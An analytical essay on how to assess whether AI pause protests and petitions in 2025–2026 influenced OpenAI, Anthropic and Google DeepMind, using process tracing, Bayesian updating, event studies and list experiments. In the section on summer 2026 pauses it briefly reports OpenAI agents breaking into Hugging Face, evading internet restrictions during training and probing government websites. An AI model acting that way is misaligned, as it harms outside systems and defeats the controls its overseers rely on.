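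Companies don't have to move through these responses in order. OpenAI stopped some of its training in 2026 without presenting this as a response to protesters. Companies can also go backwards, as Anthropic did when it withdrew a commitment to pause.

The analyst should also record how closely a response fits the demand. If protesters ask for outside testing and the company announces a scholarship fund, it has responded but conceded nothing. A close fit is evidence that the protest caused the response, since a company acting under pressure from protesters will usually do something like what they asked for.

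### Process tracing

In process tracing, the analyst lists in advance the evidence to expect if a claim is true and if each rival explanation is true. For example, if the San Francisco march of 11 July 2026 led OpenAI to pause some of its training, the people who ordered the pause must have known about the march and made their decision after it. These two conditions form a hoop test. A claim that fails the test is almost certainly false, but passing proves little, because any large local protest would meet both conditions.

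An email in which an executive proposed a pause to satisfy the protesters would nearly prove that the lab changed its policy because of the protest. Political scientists call such evidence a "smoking gun". Failing to find such an email is only weak evidence against this, since companies rarely publish their emails.

Bayes' rule turns these judgements into numbers:

odds after = odds before × *P*(evidence if the protest mattered) / *P*(evidence if it did not)

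Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a protest influenced a company. A former employee then recalls that managers discussed the protest before changing the policy. The analyst judges this recollection four times as likely if the protest influenced the company as if it did not. The odds become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31 percent. This good evidence roughly triples the probability, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

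The table shows how the two tests work from the same 10 percent, with made-up probabilities for the evidence.

| Result | Chance if the protest mattered | Chance if it did not | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the hoop test | 95% | 60% | 15% |
| Fails the hoop test | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Smoking gun found | 20% | 1% | 69% |
| No smoking gun found | 80% | 99% | 8% |

The most common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Two independent recollections, each four times as likely if the protest mattered as if it didn't, would raise the probability that it mattered from 10 percent to 64 percent. If the second person only heard the story from the first, the two recollections together would raise it only to 31 percent, the same as the first alone.

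The starting probability matters just as much. The same recollection would raise a starting probability of 1 percent to about 4 percent, and one of 30 percent to 63 percent. An analyst should therefore write down the starting probability and the reasons for it before looking at the evidence.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

The record of similar disputes may offer a starting figure. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which people made a specific demand of a company or public body over its use of AI. They found 87 candidates in a database of AI incidents, two earlier studies and the news. They kept adding cases until further ones revealed nothing new, and ended with 43. These range from British students' revolt against a grading algorithm in 2020 to lawsuits over chatbots.

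One researcher coded all 43 cases, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first coder on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed a source, and settled them by finding more evidence and discussing it. The coders had agreed on only 72 percent of cases before discussion, which shows how much a verdict can depend on who searches for the evidence.

In 30 of the 43 cases (70 percent), the coding table lists at least one substantive outcome, such as compensation, a repaired or abandoned system, or a new policy. That rate would be far too high as a starting estimate for a protest at a lab, because Pi and colleagues looked for well-documented, high-impact disputes, many of which involved courts or regulators that could force a change. They also counted outcomes whether or not the challengers caused them.

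Two of the cases resemble the lab protests much more closely than the others do: the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause, and Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike at Anthropic. Pi and colleagues coded both the response and the outcome as "symbolic or no" in each case. They write that the media covered the hunger strike, but nobody reported any dialogue from Anthropic during its 30 days.

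That coding is fair given the public sources, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not see internal responses, so it does not rule out that someone at Anthropic was swayed. The category also combines silence with symbolic gestures, which the five-part scale separates, and the data don't include the simultaneous strike at Google DeepMind. With only two close precedents, both unsuccessful, 10 percent is a reasonable but uncertain starting point.

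Pi and colleagues also identify five factors that affected how the disputes went:

- whether the harm was tangible and clearly the fault of a particular institution
- whether the challengers formed coalitions and attracted attention
- what giving in would cost the institution, and whether it had an alternative
- whether anyone could enforce a change
- how the challengers framed the problem

In four of the cases, including the grading algorithm and a harmful chatbot for people with eating disorders, the harm was immediate and the institution had an easy alternative. All four cases ended within a year. The pause letter was widely publicized, but it warned of future harm and its demand threatened the whole industry's commercial plans.

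Two disputes at Google show how much the difficulty of giving in can affect a company's response to protest. In 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google said within months that it would not renew the contract. Employees also protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, but the contract's terms prevented Google from withdrawing services, and Google continued the work.

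The researchers derived these factors from the same cases the factors explain, so their theory still needs to be tested on new ones. It predicts that narrow procedural demands on the labs will succeed more often than a demand to pause.

### Hassabis and the collective pause

PauseAI treats Demis Hassabis's January 2026 support for a pause as a success for the September 2025 protest at Google DeepMind. He appears to have voiced it in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg at Davos, which Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates to 20 January. Chang asked, in substance, whether he would back a pause if he knew the others would pause too, and he answered "I think so".

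Hassabis's answer is close to the public statement that Michaël Trazzi had demanded during his hunger strike, but Hassabis was giving a hedged personal view in reply to a hypothetical question. His answer was sympathetic but did not commit the company.

The strike could have changed his mind only if he held a different view before September 2025, and the record mostly suggests that he did not. By 2023 he had already talked of pausing in a "gray zone" shortly before AGI, so that leading scientists could work out the limits of the systems. He refused to sign the pause letter that year, but his main objection, that only the signatories would stop, does not apply to a pause that everyone joins. He later explained, "You need the whole world to pause, including China."

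He also objected that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so many more people could build dangerous systems afterwards. A collective pause does not answer that objection. "I think so" is a more favorable response, so he may have changed his mind somewhat.

Other influences were at work that January, and Hassabis was evidently willing to talk about slowing down when asked. In an interview before he went to Davos, he said that slower progress "may be a good thing" while discussing a shortage of memory chips and the decline of open research (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). On a panel the same week, he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both said they would welcome a slower pace (The Business Times, *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI*). Hassabis also called there for minimum safety standards across the world (Hindustan Times,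 2026, *WEF 2026*).

The strike may have influenced Chang's question more than Hassabis's answer. Her question set the same condition as Trazzi had, and a journalist preparing for the interview could easily have read about him. An analyst can ask her whether the strike prompted the question. If she says it did, the strike helped put Hassabis's view on the record, which is a real but modest effect. If she had never heard of the strike, the claim that it had an influence would have little support.

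The strike probably did not change Hassabis's view, and without her answer it is unclear whether it led him to state that view in public. He has since gone further. In July he proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Others have yet to adopt these proposals, and DeepMind can honour its part of a collective pause only if the rest agree.

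### Early access to Gemini 3 Pro

A stronger claim concerns safety testing. After PauseAI held a mock trial of DeepMind on 30 June 2025, PauseAI UK made the same complaint that August in an open letter to Hassabis from more than 60 British politicians. The TIME article that broke the story established that Google had not given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. That autumn, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

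Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK calls this notable, without claiming outright that the letter caused it. There is a good case that it did. Google changed its conduct after the campaign, and the change matched the complaint exactly. The case also fits the factors that Pi and colleagues identified, because the fault was clearly Google's, early access is a small concession for a company, and the campaigners were asking Google to keep its own promise.

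But Google might have done the same without any campaign. It had already made the Seoul commitments, and the institute had its own reasons to press for access. In the summer of 2025 Google also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for independent external evaluation of the riskiest models. If the institute had routinely tested Google's earlier models before release, Google may have returned to that practice after making an exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

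Dates would help separate these explanations. If Google agreed to the access before 30 June, neither the protest nor the letter can have caused it. The institute is part of the British government, so anyone can ask for the date under freedom of information law, though officials may withhold it as commercially sensitive. Pi and colleagues recommend coordinated freedom of information requests to people who want to challenge AI systems, and such requests would be equally useful to an assessor.

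Even if the campaign worked, it is harder to credit the protest alone. A letter signed by dozens of legislators and reported in TIME is a more obvious source of pressure than a few dozen protesters. The protest would share the credit if it helped to produce the letter, for example by alerting the politicians or the reporter to the complaint. PauseAI UK could find out by asking the signatories how they first heard of it.

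The campaign as a whole therefore plausibly contributed, and this is the most credible of the four cases, but the June protest's separate contribution is unproven. Researchers could also check whether Google has given the institute early access to every major model since, because a company can comply once and then stop.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

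Anthropic made the change five months after Reichstadter's fast outside its office and a month before protesters marched there to demand a conditional pause. On the five-part scale, it counts as a change of written policy, but in the opposite direction from what the protesters wanted. An organiser could argue that without the protests Anthropic would have weakened its rules further or sooner, but nothing in the public record supports this.

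There is also no sign that protesters provoked the change. Competition is the obvious explanation, since the new rule mentions it directly. Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon that week over the military use of its models, but that concerned different rules.

Anthropic's old promise to pause applied only if its safeguards fell short, but it held whatever competitors did. The marchers want a pause even if a company thinks its safeguards are adequate, but only if every other major lab joins. If Anthropic won't pause because it fears losing ground, promising to pause only if the other labs do would be much less risky for it than the promise it withdrew.

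Anthropic's leaders have since written more favourably about coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. It has not made the pledge the marchers asked for in March and July.

The protests therefore won no concession from Anthropic on pausing. The September essay is sympathetic to coordination, and it arose from a broader set of events that summer.

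### The pauses of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, the heads of the leading labs called for a slower pace, and OpenAI repeatedly halted parts of its work. The order of events does not by itself show that the protests caused these changes, though it can give that impression at first.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | March on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in San Francisco |
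| 11–13 July | OpenAI's AI agents break into Hugging Face during a test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it had paused some training for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |
| 12–13 September | Amodei calls for pacing; Altman, Musk and Hassabis express support |
| 17 September | March to OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall |
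| 20 September | One of OpenAI's agents gets around internet restrictions during training |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models |

By coincidence, the break-in at Hugging Face began on the day of the march, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

OpenAI's stated reasons for the pauses point to the security incidents. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company said the August pause was part of its effort to strengthen controls on its latest models. Reports differ over which security incident triggered the September pause. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, cited the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

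The form of OpenAI's pauses is better evidence than its stated reasons, because few executives would want to admit giving in to protesters. The company stopped the kinds of work involved in the incidents and planned to resume once it trusted its safeguards. It did not wait for other labs, ask them to join, or promise to stop if they stopped. Suppose this pattern is a quarter as likely if the July march mattered as if it did not. The probability that the march mattered then falls from the starting figure of 10 percent to about 3 percent.

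The executives' statements are harder to assess. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Hassabis called the direction of Amodei's proposal "correct" but said its details needed refining. The march of 17 September came later, so it cannot have prompted these statements. The July march could have, but so could the break-in at Hugging Face and the rapid progress of the models. The title of Amodei's proposal also echoes "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' petition of July, rather than the marchers' demand to pause, so any influence from the protests may have reached him through his own industry's staff.

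The marches were at most a minor cause of the executives' statements and probably did not contribute to OpenAI's pauses. However, the pauses weaken a common argument against the protesters, that a leading lab would always lose too much by stopping.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon shows what a response to public anger looks like. The company announced the deal at the end of February 2026, just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. On 2 March, Sam Altman published additional wording against domestic surveillance of Americans and conceded that the company had rushed. QuitGPT's rally of three dozen people outside OpenAI was on 3 March, too late to have caused the new wording. But users had been cancelling their subscriptions for days, and some of OpenAI's own staff had objected. This backlash as a whole very probably mattered, because Altman answered the critics directly, within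 days, on the point they had raised, and changing a few clauses was easy. The QuitGPT boycott may have contributed to the backlash.

### How companies respond to protest and boycott

Research on other industries helps explain why statements are so much more common than concessions. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King examined American boycotts between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted heavy media attention, and this attention did more damage to companies whose reputation was already falling. Falling sales also made companies more vulnerable.

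King's results suggest that the size of the crowd matters less than how widely the press reports the protest and how much trouble the company is already in. If so, OpenAI was more vulnerable to protests after the Hugging Face break-in than before it. But a protest's effect is also harder to isolate after a scandal, because the scandal itself gives the company reasons to change.

Companies under attack also try to improve their image. In *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013), Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts and found that the targets made more public claims about their good works afterwards. The increase was largest when the boycott got more media attention and when the company had a better reputation to protect. These claims may have nothing to do with the boycotters' complaint, and McDonnell and King think they are meant to dilute the bad publicity.

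A lab will therefore probably publish more about safety or the benefits of AI after a well-publicised protest, whether or not it intends to change anything. The increase would be an effect of the protest, but not a concession. An analyst can easily measure it by counting the lab's posts on these subjects in the weeks before and after the protest, and comparing the change with that at labs that had no protest.

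A much larger recent study, *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026), found no evidence that companies took more public stances after campaign groups targeted them or their industry. The study used language models to read roughly 52,000 articles and press releases on 836 large American companies, and identified 9,917 stances on nine divisive issues, such as climate change and abortion, between 2008 and 2025. Companies took more stances in the month when an issue peaked in the news or in Google searches, but the increase then faded.

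The two findings can both be true, because McDonnell and King counted claims of good works after a boycott, while Conway and colleagues counted positions on partisan issues after many kinds of campaigns. The Conway data covered nine issues, but AI was not one of them, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not included. Only 6 percent of the stances in that data came from a chief executive personally, whereas much of what the labs say about pausing comes from their chief executives.

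The news cycle is a serious rival explanation for any sympathetic statement by a lab. When AI risk is prominent in the news, executives will comment on it whether or not anyone is protesting. The statements of September 2026 fit this pattern well. A protest could have contributed indirectly if it had increased coverage, but the marches of 2026 mostly became part of stories that were already running.

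### What a share price can show

Investors may also react to protests, and share prices give a daily measure of their reactions. King and Sarah Soule studied protests against American corporations from 1962 to 1990 in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007). Protests hurt share prices more when they concerned workers or consumers and when they received more coverage. They hurt less when the company had already been in the news often, presumably because investors had other information. The labs are among the most heavily covered companies in the world, and their protesters' main demand concerns neither wages nor products, so King and Soule's results predict a weak reaction from investors.

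Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so it is now possible to check. An event study compares the share's return on the day of the protest with the return that the rest of the market would predict:

abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *b* × *R*ₘ)

Here *R* is the share's return that day and *R*ₘ is the market's. The analyst estimates *a* and *b* from earlier trading days. Suppose *a* is zero and *b* is 1.5, so the share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market falls 1 percent and the share falls 4 percent, the abnormal return is −4 + 1.5, or −2.5 percent.

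That may sound large, but shares in young technology companies often move by several percent for no obvious reason. If the abnormal return has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a single day's fall must exceed about 5.9 points to stand out at the usual 5 percent level. A protest is very unlikely to do that. To detect an average fall of 1 percent with 80 percent power, an analyst would need

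*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 3 / 1)² ≈ 71

protests, about five times as many as all the main actions at the labs' premises since 2023.

The protest on the first day of trading can't be tested this way, because there are no earlier prices from which to estimate *a* and *b*. Analysts usually want at least 100 trading days, so the first usable protest would be in about mid-April 2027. For a march on a Saturday, the relevant return is Monday's, which will also reflect other weekend news. It makes sense to use a group of AI companies as the comparison instead of the entire market, because news about AI moves their share prices together. But if investors feared that a protest would lead to regulation of the whole industry, this comparison would hide the effect.

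Alphabet, Google's parent, has been listed for much longer, but DeepMind is only one part of a very large company. OpenAI postponed its listing.

A fall in the share price would show that investors expected the protest to cost Anthropic money, but not that Anthropic had changed its policy. The documents that listed companies publish are more useful for detecting a policy change. American listed companies have to describe their main risks to investors every year, and an analyst can compare the wording from one year to the next. If Anthropic began to list protests or a coordinated pause among its risks, it would at least be acknowledging them. Shareholders can also propose resolutions, and the votes are public.

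### Genetically modified crops

Protesters have slowed a powerful industry's technology before. In the late 1990s, European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops helped halt new approvals for several years. Harrison compared that campaign with the AI protests in 2023, choosing it partly because GM crops, like AI at the time, had not caused a large disaster. The comparison is based on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, with another ten hours spent on the lessons for AI. Harrison disclosed having taken part in AI protests.

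Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Several governments banned particular crops in 1997. The British supermarket Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other big European chains followed by the spring of 1999. In June 1999, five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which amounted to a moratorium.

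Harrison draws some encouragement from this for AI protesters. The GM protests were often small, and a few people in costume could attract a lot of attention. But the campaigners had advantages that the AI groups lacked in 2023. They had allies in government, especially in the Green parties, and countries could act on their own. The timing also helped, because an epidemic of mad cow disease had destroyed trust in food regulators and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997 made genetic technology look sinister, though neither involved GM crops.

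These events are confounders. Harrison argues that they worked together with activism, which is likely, but one continent's history isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. The case was also chosen because the protesters won.

The supermarkets' role is the most relevant to companies. Dropping GM ingredients cost them little because ordinary ones were available and shoppers saw no great benefit in GM ones. Their decisions then signalled to politicians that consumers did not want the technology. Harrison doubted that a similar campaign could stop AI development, because the labs were losing money at the time and did not depend on short-term profit, many people used their products for free, and AI had too many uses for an effective boycott. Harrison thought it more plausible that pressure could get companies to adopt additional safety policies, and the Gemini 3 Pro case is consistent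 with that.

The point about profit is out of date, because Anthropic now has public shareholders who watch its sales. The point about alternatives has also changed, because when OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract, its customers could switch to Anthropic within minutes, much as shoppers could buy ordinary tomato purée. This gives a boycott some power over how one lab behaves compared with another, but much less power to make all of them stop, because customers who leave one lab mostly switch to another.

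## Measuring the views of lab employees

AI researchers are scarce and labs compete to hire them, so a lab has good reason to care what its staff think. This is why some organisers protest outside lab offices. Michaël Trazzi says he wants to "show up where the employees are".

His timing has not always suited that aim. The marches of 21 March and 11 July were both on Saturdays, when most employees are at home, and only the September march was on a working day. Employees could still have seen the Saturday marches online, so an assessor should find out how many noticed a protest before asking whether it changed their minds. If 5 percent of employees noticed a march and it persuaded 10 percent of those, it persuaded 0.5 percent of all employees.

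### Changes that outsiders can see

A protest could affect an employee in at least five ways, and outsiders can reliably observe only two of them.

| Change | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|
| The employee privately becomes more worried | Nothing, unless they answer a survey |
| They raise the worry at work | Little, unless someone leaks it or describes it later |
| They sign a public letter | The signature, and the name if they give it |
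| They refuse to work on a project | Little, since they usually settle it with a manager |
| They resign | The departure, but the reason only if they state it |

Employees may start to speak up without having changed their minds. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for hiding an unpopular view, and argued that people may suddenly voice it once they learn that others share it. Employees can learn this directly from a letter by colleagues. From a crowd outside, they mostly learn what strangers think. However, Hindustan Times reported that the July march included AI industry professionals, and some employees may have known them.

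Employees may also change their minds and say nothing. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Public silence is therefore weak evidence that a protest had no effect.

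### Conversations, surveys and leaks

Protesters' accounts of talking to employees are the easiest evidence to collect, but the people who stop to talk are not typical. Suppose 600 employees walk past a picket, 12 stop, and nine of those are sympathetic. The protesters will remember that three-quarters of the employees they met agreed with them, but they know only that 1.5 percent of those who walked past did. Counting everyone who walks past would at least let them calculate the second figure.

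Anonymous surveys have a similar problem, because people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. If 20 percent of a lab's staff favour a pause and 30 percent of them respond, compared with 10 percent of everyone else, supporters will make up 43 percent of the responses. Outside researchers also lack a complete staff list to sample from. The company has one, but its employees may not trust it to keep their answers anonymous.

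Surveys of AI researchers in general are a poor substitute for surveys of lab employees. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed about 2,800 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Roughly a third thought slower AI progress would be better for humanity, and a slightly larger share preferred faster progress. Many respondents worked at universities, and the question was not about protests or a conditional pause.

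Leaked messages can reveal what employees say to each other, but only those messages that somebody chose to leak and a reporter chose to publish. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, walked employees through three proposals for pacing AI development. This doesn't show what the employees thought about pacing. A fair measure would need every message about pacing from before and after a protest, and only the company has those.

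Measuring a protest's effect on attitudes requires surveys of the same company's staff before and after the protest. The organisers cite no such surveys. Without them, nobody can say whether the marches made lab employees more sympathetic to a pause, less sympathetic or neither.

### The list experiment

Employees may not answer honestly even in an anonymous survey. A list experiment lets them report a sensitive view without revealing it individually. The researcher randomly divides them into two groups and gives one group a short list of harmless statements:

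- I have worked at a university.
- I cycle to work.
- I own a pet.
- I would like to work fewer hours.

The other group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "My company should stop training larger models if its competitors do too." Everyone reports only how many of the statements apply to them. An employee who answers "two" has not disclosed which two. Because chance decided who got which list, any difference between the groups' averages should come from the added statement:

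share holding the view = (average for the long list) − (average for the short list)

Suppose 100 people see each list. The short-list group reports agreeing with 170 statements in total, an average of 1.7, and the long-list group reports agreeing with 210, an average of 2.1. The difference is 0.4, so an estimated 40 percent hold the sensitive view.

The method protects privacy at the cost of precision, because the harmless statements add random variation. If individual counts have a standard deviation *s*, and *n* people see each list, the margin of error is

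1.96 × *s* × √(2 / *n*)

With *s* at 1 and *n* at 100, the margin of error is 28 percentage points, so if the estimate is 40 percent, the true share could be from 12 to 68 percent. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 770 people per list, or 1,540 in all. A direct question would need about 96 people for the same margin.

Measuring the effect of a protest is harder still, because it takes two such surveys. Each survey would need about 6,300 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point change, which is more than the roughly 5,600 employees Anthropic had on LinkedIn in July 2026. Asking the same people twice would reduce the number needed, but a company would still have to get a large part of its staff to answer.

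The harmless statements should also include some that rarely apply to the same person, because someone to whom all four apply and who agrees with the sensitive one would have to answer "five", which reveals their view. Asking a third group the sensitive question directly also helps, since a difference between the two estimates suggests how many people hide their view. At a lab whose chief executive has endorsed pacing, people might hide their opposition to it.

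### Who organised "Pacing the Frontier"

The best candidate for an effect of protest on employees is the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which appeared 17 days after the San Francisco march. It asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but it does not ask any company to slow down now.

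*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the site from launch day, has 1,134 signatures, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. Of these, 533 are from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison, so most of the signers had agreed to sign before the launch. The relevant interval after the march is therefore shorter than 17 days.

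Many employees signed the letter, but they are a small share of the companies' staff. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes Andrew Trask's estimates, which take staff numbers from LinkedIn. By his count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of the launch. Employees who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree, since some may never have seen the letter.

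Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Signing was therefore not an act of dissent at either company, and some employees may have felt their managers expected them to sign.

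The date drafting began does not appear to be public. The earliest report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were circulating the petition seems to be Bloomberg's, summarised in Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question*. That report already mentions the intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI connected to its own models on 21 July.

The date of the first draft is not public. If the organisers had a draft before 11 July, neither the march nor the intrusion can have given them the idea, though either could have brought in signatures. It would have been very fast to get more than 1,100 people at competing companies to agree on a text within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that the work started earlier. Guidelight or Encode could settle the question by publishing the date.

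### Why employees signed

By the end of launch day, seventy signers had left public comments, none of which mentions a protest. Many of the comments are about the speed of progress, competition between companies and AI systems taking over AI research. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month. His colleague Max Kaufmann said he was "quite scared of the pace of progress".

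This silence is weak evidence that the march didn't influence employees. Only one of the 70, Walker Smith of Meta, mentions the intrusion at Hugging Face, although news reports linked the petition to it. If an incident that alarmed the whole industry got one mention, a march that influenced a few employees could easily get none. Staff may also be reluctant to credit protesters who chant insults about their chief executive.

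People's stated reasons are also better evidence of what they believe than of what led them to believe it. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), a Google engineer says he signed for "a very simple reason: I agree with the statement." To learn what persuaded him, an assessor would have to ask when he came to agree and what he had seen or read by then.

At least one signer had formed his views before the 2026 marches in San Francisco. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic explained why he signed by linking to an essay on restraining AI development, dated 19 March, two days before the first march.

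The petition also differs from what the marchers wanted, because it asked a government to make pacing possible rather than asking chief executives for a pledge. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). thezvi thinks that choosing "pacing" over words such as "pause" or "slowdown" attracted people who would not have signed a stronger text.

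The signers also did not all want the same thing, so it would be a mistake to count every signature as support for the marchers' demand. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing without proper care could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a rushed one.

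The petition does share one argument with the marchers, that no company can safely slow down alone. But the signers need not have learned it from them, because Demis Hassabis had already voiced support for a collective pause in January 2026, two months before the first San Francisco march.

Several other events could explain the petition better:

- On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.
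- On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause and said that Claude, its AI model, was writing more than 80 percent of its code.
- On 9 July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that includes a former OpenAI researcher, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).
- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

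Anthropic's June announcement is the closest match. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the company said it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" dangerous work. Seven weeks later, the petition's signers wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time". Anthropic connected the petition to its June research when it announced its support.

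The intrusion probably affected how many people signed. Gold (2026) notes in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the petition came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure. An employee who had hesitated in early July had a new reason to sign by the end of the month.

Comparing companies gives little evidence that the march led employees to sign. Meta was not on the July route, yet 62 of its employees signed. xAI's offices were on the March route, but thezvi found the company conspicuously missing from the list. The companies differ in many other ways, but this pattern fits an industry-wide cause better than it fits protests at particular offices.

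The July march probably did not prompt the petition. It may have added some signatures, but there is no way to estimate how many from the public record.

### Resignations

An employee gives up more by resigning than by signing a letter, so a resignation is better evidence of conviction. But people leave large companies every week. OpenAI had about 10,500 employees on LinkedIn in July 2026. If a tenth of them left each year, about 20 would leave in an average week, and an organiser could find a departure after any protest and attribute it to the protest.

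The assessor should therefore count only resignations with a stated reason that fits the protest, and compare the number after protests with the number at other times. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March 2026, four days after QuitGPT's rally outside the company. She said that OpenAI had not deliberated enough over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her reason matches the protesters' complaint, but the Pentagon contract is enough to explain both the rally and her resignation.

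Employees had also begun to object before the rally. While OpenAI was still reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon, staff at OpenAI and Google signed a joint letter against giving in to the government's demands, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They wrote that the pressure on the companies would work only "if none of us know where the others stand".

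Jacob Coxon's case is closer to what the pause protesters want. He signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee, then left in early September and warned that AI could kill all humans, as NDTV reported. He gave up unvested shares, which makes his concern more credible. Trazzi appealed to staff to quit at the march of 17 September, but Coxon had already left. The July march outside Anthropic took place before he left, but so did other events that alarmed employees that summer. Asking him whether the protests influenced him would be more useful than trying to infer it from the dates.

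A researcher who resigns may also continue developing AI at another lab. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that it had prioritized products over safety, and then joined Anthropic. He signed the July petition as an Anthropic employee. An assessor should record where people go next, since protesters who want development to stop gain little when a researcher moves to a competitor.

If appeals to quit succeed, they would also distort surveys of the remaining staff. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees favour a pause and 100 of those resign. Support among the rest falls from 30 percent to 22 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Hiring can change this percentage too, especially at fast-growing companies. A survey should therefore follow the same people, including those who leave.

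### Project Maven and activism inside companies

In their review *Social Activism in and Around Organizations* (2016), Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta distinguish activists by their relationship to the organisation they want to change. Employees know how it makes decisions and can talk to the people who make them, but they depend on it for their pay and careers. Outsiders risk less by being confrontational, but they know less about the organisation and have less access to its decision-makers. The two groups can therefore help each other, for example when protesters draw attention to a problem that employees then raise internally.

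Some evidence suggests that outside protest can work through disagreements inside companies. *From Streets to Suites* (2009), by Klaus Weber, Hayagreeva Rao and L.G. Thomas, examines how German drug companies responded to the movement against genetic engineering in the 1980s. It argues that the movement slowed investment in biotechnology partly by making it look riskier and partly by influencing internal debates among managers. The study drew on interviews and company archives, which nobody assessing the AI protests has.

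The campaign against Project Maven at Google shows how much employees can achieve, but it began without prompting from protesters. Staff were already objecting internally when Gizmodo reported the Pentagon contract in March 2018. Employees then petitioned against the contract, and about a dozen resigned. Academics outside the company published a letter of support after the campaign had begun.

The evidence that this campaign mattered is unusually good. Gizmodo reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff on 1 June that the company would not renew the contract and that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Her reported explanation is close to a "smoking gun" in process tracing, though it was leaked and does not distinguish the employees' pressure from the bad publicity.

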